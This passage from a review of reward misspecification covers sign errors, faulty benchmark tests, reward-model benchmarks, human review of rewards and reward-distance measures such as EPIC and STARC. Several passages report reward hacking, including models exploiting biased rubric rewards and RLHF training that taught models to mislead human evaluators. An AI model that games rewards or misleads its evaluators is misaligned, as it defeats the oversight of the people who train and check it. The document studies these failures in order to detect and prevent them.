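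More tests of the same kind would not help with spills. According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), people choose metamorphic relations by hand, which takes a deep understanding of the problem, and a program that violates none of them may still be faulty. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) points out that testers also have no agreed rule for when they have checked enough relations.

A program could suggest relations that the designer hasn't thought of. It could take a recorded run, change one quantity at a time, such as the battery's charge or the level of coffee in the cup, and list every change that leaves the return the same. The designer would then only have to notice that the coffee level shouldn't be on the list. The program can test changes to the coffee level only if the simulator tracks it.

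### Tests from a shared specification

In the LessWrong thread *is anyone working on formally verified ai toolchains*, a commenter suggested generating unit tests from a specification to help get the sign of a reward right. If somebody shared such a specification, or the tool that generates the tests, others could analyse and improve it.

The proposal suits the parts of a reward that many projects have in common. When developers train a language model with a reward model and a KL penalty, the total reward should rise with the reward model's score and fall as the output moves away from the starting model's. A shared specification could generate two tests from this:

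- Of two continuations with the same probabilities under both models, the one with the higher score gets the higher total.
- Of two continuations with the same score, the one whose probability has grown more in training gets the lower total.

The 2019 GPT-2 bug reversed the effect of the score but left the penalty working, so the code would have failed the first test and passed the second. Code that negated the whole reward would fail both. A further test could run one training step on two continuations and check that the better one becomes more likely. This would also cover the minus signs in the loss and the optimiser.

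Projects have much less of their intent in common. A general specification would not mention coffee, so the designer would still have to think of spills. Tests generated from a specification also repeat any mistake in it. The proposal therefore helps with verification, but validation still depends on the people who inspect the specification.

### Why passing says little under optimisation

Suppose a reward function passes 1,000 tests on cases picked at random from the outputs it will score. If it failed on a fraction p of such cases, the chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

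For many programs that would be good enough, because users would rarely meet a failure. But an agent that maximises a reward looks for the outputs that score highest. Suppose the reward wrongly scores 0.1% of outputs as the best. That rate is well below the tester's limit, and 1,000 random tests would miss every such output 37% of the time. A search over 5,000 outputs would find at least one about 99% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and would keep one because it has the highest score. If the rate were one in a million, 1,000 tests would almost certainly all pass, but a search over 5 million outputs would still find an error about 99% of the time.

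This calculation fits a method that samples many outputs and keeps the best. Training by gradient steps is different, because each output influences the update in proportion to its probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* contains a theorem about a simplified model with a single prompt, in which two rewards differ only on some set of outputs. Policies trained on the two rewards stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T, provided that the starting policy gives that set a probability of at most

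2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

Here Δ is the largest difference between the rewards, and B is the length of the longest feature vector that the policy uses to represent an output. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of outputs. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about 1 in 2 million for T = 1 and about 1 in 49 billion for T = 2. An error on sufficiently unlikely outputs is therefore harmless for a while, but the limit shrinks quickly as training continues.

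*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which the researchers deliberately biased the reward towards certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise. They tested each of these four biases on two datasets. When the bias favoured certain words or self-praise, the biased reward kept rising after a certain point while the unbiased reward fell or levelled off. Two of the eight combinations showed no hacking. The researchers suspect that the model rarely behaved in the rewarded way to begin with and would have needed much longer to discover it.

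### Searching for the test cases

Before training, a tester can look for errors in the reward function by searching for the outputs that optimisation would favour and showing them to a person. The simplest way is to sample 5,000 outputs, rank them by the quantity that training will increase, and read the top ten. With GPT-2's reversed reward, the top ten would probably have been sexually explicit.

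Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a more thorough method called ReQueST. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, which lets it construct runs that never took place. It then looks for runs of four types:

- runs to which the reward model gives a high reward, since some of these will be mistakes
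- runs to which it gives a low reward, to check that it has the right idea of danger
- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs unlike any that the user has labelled so far

The user labels each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns from the labels. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts on the reward only after that.

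One experiment used a flat map with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal in training, so it rarely encountered the trap, but it started near the trap in the test. Methods that used labels only on behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST constructed positions inside the trap and had them labelled. It learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

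This eases the oracle problem, because the person no longer has to imagine the failure in advance. A search for the coffee robot's highest return would produce a dash along the corridor, and anyone watching the video could see the coffee spill, but only if the model of the environment includes liquid. Restricting the search to realistic runs can help or hurt. On the map, ReQueST worked only when it could construct runs that the agent could not really have made, whereas in a car-racing game it did best when every run had to be physically possible.

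In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward simulated the user and never made a mistake. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports a trial with real people in a three-dimensional environment. The method worked there too, but building the model of the environment took 160 person-hours of safe exploration, compared with 10 person-hours of feedback on the reward.

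Newer work looks for whole categories of error. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of responses that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for each preference, and tested them by altering the responses. The explanations that held up revealed six potential ways to exploit the model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Training on data based on these findings improved three reward models on bias benchmarks, with little loss of general accuracy. However, a sample of 50 pairs will reveal only habits that affect many responses, and would probably miss an error that affects one output in a thousand.

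### When the tests define success

For coding tasks, the tests are often the reward, so errors in the tests are errors in the reward. Recent audits of two coding benchmarks give an idea of how common these errors are.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of a fault and the code before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes two sets of hidden tests, one for the fault and one for everything that worked before. Three experts had checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of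 the 138.

The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty. The 59% rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were selected because a good model kept failing them, and such problems are more likely than others to be faulty. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own evaluations.

Most of the faults made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test file imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three bugs. Its tests covered all three, but its description covered only one.

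An agent can still learn something undesirable from a test that rejects correct work. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem statement did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A reward based on that test would favour memory over programming skill.

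After this audit, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

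Some of these tasks have the opposite fault. Their tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. The agents gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures could be too low, because wrong work that passes is recorded as a success, and auditors who start from failures will tend to overlook it. The audit of SWE-bench Verified considered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests with this fault.

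Accepting wrong work is more dangerous in a reward function than rejecting correct work, because training makes the accepted mistakes more common, while rejecting correct work mostly slows learning.

Giving partial credit for each test passed can also fail, even when every test is correct. In one experiment in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a small language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. If it already satisfied one much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard at the start, either reward tended to work.

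### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A benchmark for reward models is a large set of ordering tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance to the question, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best model in the paper scored 84% overall but only 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

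Other benchmarks test whether irrelevant features affect the score. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes tests for a preference for length, repetition or agreement with the user. It also introduces 1,000 pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter response. The other response in each pair is at least 30% longer and has at least as much formatting. A model that rewards only length would get every pair wrong.

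Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, in effect ran metamorphic tests on ten leading reward models. They altered the prompts and answers of an older benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation. Accuracy fell substantially across models and in many cases dropped below chance. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct answer presented its result in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%, so a high score on the original questions partly reflected recognition of the format.

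How well a benchmark score predicts results depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a language model. The quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly (0.87) with the benchmark score. This makes sense, since the benchmark's own task, picking the best of four answers, is almost the same. They then trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 50% to 68% did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped, because they had been built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

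Later studies found even weaker links between benchmark accuracy and results after training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used each of 13 reward models to train four language models, and found that benchmark accuracy poorly predicted the improvement in true reward, which it approximated with another reward model. It then stopped counting an error if the worse answers still scored below the language model's average, because training would not push the model towards them. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge what suits a particular user, predicted the ranking after training better than two older benchmarks did, but its rank correlation was only 0.37.

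A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. The models' scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. When the researchers used each one to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily both times, but answer quality improved with one reward model and collapsed with the other.

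Lai and colleagues then checked the explanations behind the correct verdicts. In their example, somebody says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model rightly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only cites the sympathetic reply's bullet points as the reason. A language model trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points. On the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% of the correct verdicts by the reward model that caused the collapse had unsound explanations, compared with 20% to 40% for the other reward model.

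Training on verdicts alone can make unsound explanations more common. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the better of the two models only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound explanations also rose, from 40% to 47%. When they also required a sound explanation, accuracy reached 76.3% and the unsound share fell to 29%. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the other models' explanations agreed with them, so the unsound shares depend on its criteria for a good explanation.

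## How well do people review reward functions and formal specifications?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The paper passed peer review at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, with a minus sign missing from the formula for the reward model's loss.

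### A minus sign missing in print

In the conference proceedings, Stiennon and colleagues give the loss as

loss = E[log σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y₁₋ᵢ))]

Here x is a post, yᵢ is the summary that the person preferred, y₁₋ᵢ is the other one, and r is the reward model's score. E stands for the average over all comparisons, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability that the person prefers the first summary. A later version of the paper, from February 2022, has

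loss = −E[log σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y₁₋ᵢ))]

If the reward model scores the preferred summary 2 points above the other, log σ(2) is about −0.13, and if it scores it 2 points below, log σ(−2) is about −2.13. Under the first formula, the second case has the lower loss. Because training minimises the loss, it would teach the reward model to score the rejected summary higher. Training would also never converge, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With the minus sign, the losses are about 0.13 and 2.13, so training teaches the model to score the preferred summary higher.

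The code was almost certainly right. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Training on reversed scores would have pushed the summaries towards what people reject.

The mistake probably survived because experienced readers know what the formula should be and fill in the missing sign themselves. A diagram in the same paper also omits the sign, as does the loss formula in the GPT-2 paper, whose method Stiennon and colleagues adapted. A reader can find the error in a minute by substituting 2 and −2 into the formula.

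### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up a list of eight faults for reviewers to look for:

- Unsafe shaping: the reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.
- Wrong order: the reward ranks two drives differently from the way nearly everyone would.
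- Wrong risk tolerance: the reward favours driving at a level of danger that people would not accept.
- Loopholes: trained agents show a bad habit that earns them reward.
- Missing attributes: an outcome that people care about has no effect on the reward.
- Redundant attributes: two terms count the same outcome.
- Trial and error: the designer adjusted the reward to make agents perform better.
- Incomplete description: the publication leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run.

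Any of the first four shows that the reward is faulty, while the last four are only warnings. Knox and colleagues applied the list to 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely, writing to the authors for missing details. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten examined closely used shaping, and none of these eight stated the true reward separately or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

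"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the return from a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with the return from leaving the car parked. Of the nine rewards for which both returns could be estimated, seven gave the crash the higher return. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 point, while even total collision damage subtracts only 0.00002 under the paper's interpretation. A crash halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore returns about 501, and staying parked returns 0. The signs of both terms are right, but the damage penalty is too small to change the ranking.

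The other two rewards ranked parking above crashing, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would tolerate. One of them was for a car crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second limit, or 100 steps. The returns are then

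- 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a successful crossing,
- −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 for a crash halfway,
- −1 for staying parked.

If p is the chance of success, trying to cross returns the same on average as staying parked when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835. Crossing is therefore the better choice under this reward even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one collision for every 110 metres of driving. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

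By the same equation, the collision penalty would have to be about 1.8 million points instead of 10 to limit the acceptable crash rate to one in a million crossings. The acceptable rate also depends on the time limit, which seems unrelated to safety. When something blocked the car's view, the limit was 60 seconds, so staying parked returned −3. If a crossing still took 4 seconds, crossing would have a higher expected return than staying parked at any crash rate up to 35%.

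Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. If the penalty is large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn never to move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest writing the true penalty into the reward, but starting training with a smaller one as temporary shaping and raising it to the full value as the agent improves.

### How designers judge their own rewards

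Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards this way. All 30 had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Each participant chose a learning algorithm and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the aim exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it.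 But 97% of participants added rewards for something else.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted an invalid reward, meaning that the reward's best policy did worse than the policy for the exact reward in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were as far apart as possible.

One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1), worst to be both (−1), and better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35). With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole run, earning 0.3 a step. In the worst layout of the 4 × 4 grid, the food is nine steps from the water. Even if a trip to the food goes well, the agent earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1 for each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty,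 and −1 for each of the nine steps back. That is roughly 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, less than half of what it earns by drinking.

Each of the four numbers is a sensible rating of how good a state is. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A reviewer who read the reward one state at a time would, like its designer, find each number sensible and approve it.

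Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward that each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that did better than their submission with at least one of the algorithms. The threshold for "better" was low, at about four more steps without hunger per 200-step run, but some differences were far larger. With the DDQN algorithm, one participant's submitted reward produced less than one step without hunger per run, while a reward they had tried but not submitted produced about 28.

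In a separate experiment without participants, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A designer who judges a reward by watching one agent learn is therefore also judging that agent's settings.

### A score for comparing rewards

A computer can do much of the arithmetic that these designers got wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs from best to worst, and a program ranks the same runs by their returns. If neither ranking has ties, the score is

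(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal.

Suppose the coffee robot's designer ranks four runs from best to worst: arriving at step 3, arriving at step 12, arriving at step 20, and never arriving. The correct reward agrees with the designer on all six pairs of runs and scores 1. With the step reward reversed, the returns are 13, 22, 30 and 20, which agree with the designer on two pairs and disagree on four, so the score is (2 − 4)/6 ≈ −0.33. Reversing only the bonus gives 0.33, and reversing both signs gives −1. But the reward that ignores spills also scores 1 unless the designer includes a run with a spill.

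Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards and a ranked set of 12 runs, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 93% with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart of the rankings. The rise was about 28 to 30 percentage points; the 41% gain given in the abstract is relative.

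The participants had the ranked runs in every condition, so their difficulty was in comparing that ranking with the returns. The ranking came from the task's true measure of success, as if from an expert who never makes a mistake. The study therefore shows that people are bad at working out in their heads what a reward implies, and that a simple calculation largely solves this. It doesn't show how well the score works when the ranking is wrong or the runs leave out something important.

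In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should land on a pad between two flags. All participants saw 15 pairs of runs, which run an expert preferred in each pair, and the return their current weights gave each run. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for their weights. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five.

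The groups were very small. The standard error in the group without the score was also 20 percentage points, which is what five participants would produce if one succeeded every time and the other four never did. The work was slow in both groups, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

### Reading temporal logic

People also misread formal specifications, which are meant to remove ambiguity. In 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann showed 62 people sets of temporal logic rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. They asked the participants whether the rules guaranteed that the agent would complete its task and avoid harm. The participants were right about 45% of the time, whether they read the original formulas, an English translation or a decision tree.

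Participants tended to approve whatever they read, so they judged valid specifications more accurately than invalid ones. In a safety review, this is worse than the opposite bias, because the purpose is to find invalid specifications. People with experience of formal methods did only slightly better than the rest, but they were more confident, including when they were wrong.

Ben Greenman and colleagues studied how people misread linear temporal logic, a common specification language, and found that certain mistakes recur. One is reading a formula as if it began with "always" when it doesn't. With no operator in front of it, the formula "the cup is level" applies only to the first moment of a run, but many readers think it applies to the whole run. A robot carrying coffee could satisfy this formula and still spill the coffee on the second step.

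Readers also often misunderstand "until". In the standard logic, "the cup stays level until the robot arrives" requires the robot to arrive at some point, but they think a robot that holds the cup level forever without arriving would satisfy the formula. Somebody who makes this mistake might reject a good specification or add a redundant requirement to arrive. Conversely, a designer who uses a weaker form of "until" without noticing would approve a robot that never arrives.

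A version in plain words doesn't always expose a mistake either, since Li's continuity axiom had the same fault in words and in Lean.

### Judges who lack the evidence

Sometimes the information provided is not enough for anyone to judge correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that ordinary training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Researchers who had planned to build on this work examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was correct.

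The language model in training received only the beginning of the story. The critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They then reran one experiment with a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and added instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen slightly while the reward increased.

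The missing text explains only part of the result. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have made some difference. The critics didn't repeat the study's tests with human evaluators or rerun the version whose reward model was trained specifically for this task.

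The researchers replied that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. They said that real evaluators often have no time to read a long text, and that nobody had instructed or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. Weak evaluators are reasonable to study, but the critics say the paper never mentions the missing story. If so, its peer reviewers had no chance to consider how much the missing story mattered. A metamorphic test on the code would have exposed the problem, because replacing the story with another would have left every reward unchanged.

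People and models have the same difficulty when they review behaviour from video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. In one run of the Eureka method, the language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the initial check of the code, but the trained agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Some methods therefore add a second reviewer, a model that looks at images of the trained agent and rates how well it completed the task.

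Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the agent had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's own score on simple tasks for a robot arm (0.78), but the correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's arm scored well on the task's standard reward, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Neither a person watching the video nor a model that receives only images can see force.

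Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the benchmark. Nine policies for humanoid robots earned more than three quarters of the standard reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The raters were therefore right to distrust the score in these cases. However, their ratings correlated less with each other for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83).

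One remedy is to give the reviewer measurements as well as pictures. The researchers did this in ERA-U, whose judging model also receives numerical data about the robot's state. ERA-U outperformed the method they started from and all but one of the published methods that could use the benchmark's score directly. The researchers also made four other changes, so the measurements may explain only part of the improvement.

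People judge rewards best when they compare two concrete runs and can see the relevant measurements. They are likely to miss whatever nobody has thought to measure. Adding reviewers may not help, since three experts had checked each of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified without screening it out.

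## Can a reward be compared with the one that was intended?

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient checks a reward against a person's ranking of a few runs. If someone could write down the intended reward, a program could compare the two rewards over every possible policy. Comparing their code line by line would not be enough, because very different programs can express the same objective and nearly identical ones can express opposite objectives.

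### One objective, many formulas

The coffee robot's reward is −1 for each step and 10 on arrival. Another designer might give no reward during the run, then 10 − T if the robot arrives at step T, or −20 if it never arrives. Every run has the same return under both rewards, though the code looks different. A third designer might multiply all the numbers by 100, which changes the returns but not their order. By contrast, the one-character change from −1 to +1 makes the robot delay its arrival.

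Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes how it ranks policies, and neither does potential-based shaping. Applying all the step penalties at the end of a run is an example of shaping. The potential is the number of steps so far, and it drops to zero when the run ends. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the task can't end early.

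*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another harmless change, called S′-redistribution. When chance decides the next state, only the average reward for an action matters. Suppose one move in ten fails and leaves the robot where it was. A designer could replace the reward of −1 per move with −3 for a move that succeeds and +17 for one that fails, since the average is still 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 17 = −1. According to a proof cited in *STARC* (Skalse and colleagues), two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

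Redistribution is harmless only while the failure rate stays the same. In a corridor where one move in five fails, the second reward averages 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 17 = +1 per move, so the robot gains by pacing up and down. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever a new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward that was equivalent in the old environment can have any average in the new one. A reward with the right sign in a simulator can therefore have the wrong sign in a real building, even if the code is unchanged.

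### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which a program can compute without training an agent. The first step removes any shaping by converting each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

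The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for a state, an action and a next state drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. If a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, these averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs, so the potentials cancel. The last term removes any constant.

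Suppose a robot is always either in the kitchen or at the desk, its task never ends, and γ = 0.5. The intended reward is 1 for each step that ends at the desk. A second designer adds shaping with a potential of 2 at the desk and 0 in the kitchen. The table gives both rewards and their standard forms, calculated with all states equally likely.

| Step | Intended reward | With shaping | Standard form of both | Standard form of the negated reward |
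|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to desk | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Desk to kitchen | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay at the desk | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, over steps drawn from a chosen coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The intended reward and its shaped version have a correlation of only 0.71 as written, but their standard forms are identical, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Negating the intended reward reverses every sign in its standard form, so ρ = −1 and the distance is √(2/2) = 1, the largest possible. Any reward that isn't equivalent to a constant is at this distance from its negation. Uncorrelated rewards are at a distance of about 0.71. The measure is called a pseudometric because two different rewards may be at distance zero, as *Reward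 Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

EPIC can also distinguish rewards that happen to produce the same behaviour. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two rewards for a small grid share an optimal policy when every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

The random draws in the first step can pair states that no single move connects, such as the two ends of the coffee robot's corridor. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate for these impossible moves, because its training data included none.

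### From distance to regret

A distance is useful to a designer only if a small value guarantees low regret. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of following the best policy for the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the intended reward (the root of its mean square). K is a number large enough that neither reward's best policy takes any step more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does.

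This bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if D is below 1/(8K). Even with perfect coverage (K = 1), that requires a correlation above about 0.97. With K = 100, D must be below 0.00125.

The bound also depends on how the designer writes the intended reward. In the kitchen example, the shaped reward has twice the typical size of the original, so its bound is twice as large for the same objective. Skalse and colleagues make the general criticism that shaping can make ‖R‖ enormous while the best and worst policies hardly differ in value. They add that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies alike. The −1 and −3/+17 versions of the coffee robot's moving cost are an example.

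STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove the effects of redistribution as well as shaping. One way is to pick any fixed policy and replace each reward with how much better or worse the action is than that policy's average result. The metric then divides each standardised reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance reflects the angle between the two rewards in the space of visit counts.

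"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proves two bounds for every STARC distance d between the written and intended rewards. If policy B scores at least as high as policy A under the written reward, switching from A to B loses at most U × d of the range between the best and worst intended values. At least one such switch loses L × d of this range or more. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen metric. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

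In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78 and that of the comparable STARC metric was 0.86. Results were worse in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated arm that moves towards a target, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate distances by sampling, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their estimates correctly placed the negated reward farthest from the original, at 1.71, but they placed a shaped version of the original at 0.90, when its true distance is 0. That error is nearly half the scale, so such estimates can be used to rank candidate rewards but not to confirm that one of them is right.

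EPIC is still useful to a designer who plans to move the robot from the simulator to the real corridor. STARC gives the −3/+17 reward a distance of zero in the simulator, which is correct there but does not reveal a problem in the corridor. EPIC gives a positive distance that does not depend on how the environment behaves, so it still applies after the move. With STARC, the designer would have to repeat the calculation using the real failure rate.

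### Small errors and large regret

Developers of learned rewards usually measure average error on a set of examples, or accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Neither bounds regret, for the same reason that the EPIC theorem includes K. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one step in 10,000, where it is 10 points too high. Its average error is only 0.001, but a policy that spends all its time on that step receives 10 points too many every time.

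Gleave and colleagues built such a reward, called Mirage, for a task in which an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Measured over random movement, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 for Mirage and 0.036 for a good learned reward. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the learned reward and −5.2 for those trained on the true one. With a mixture of random and expert movement, which reached the distant spot more often, the distance to Mirage rose to 0.397.

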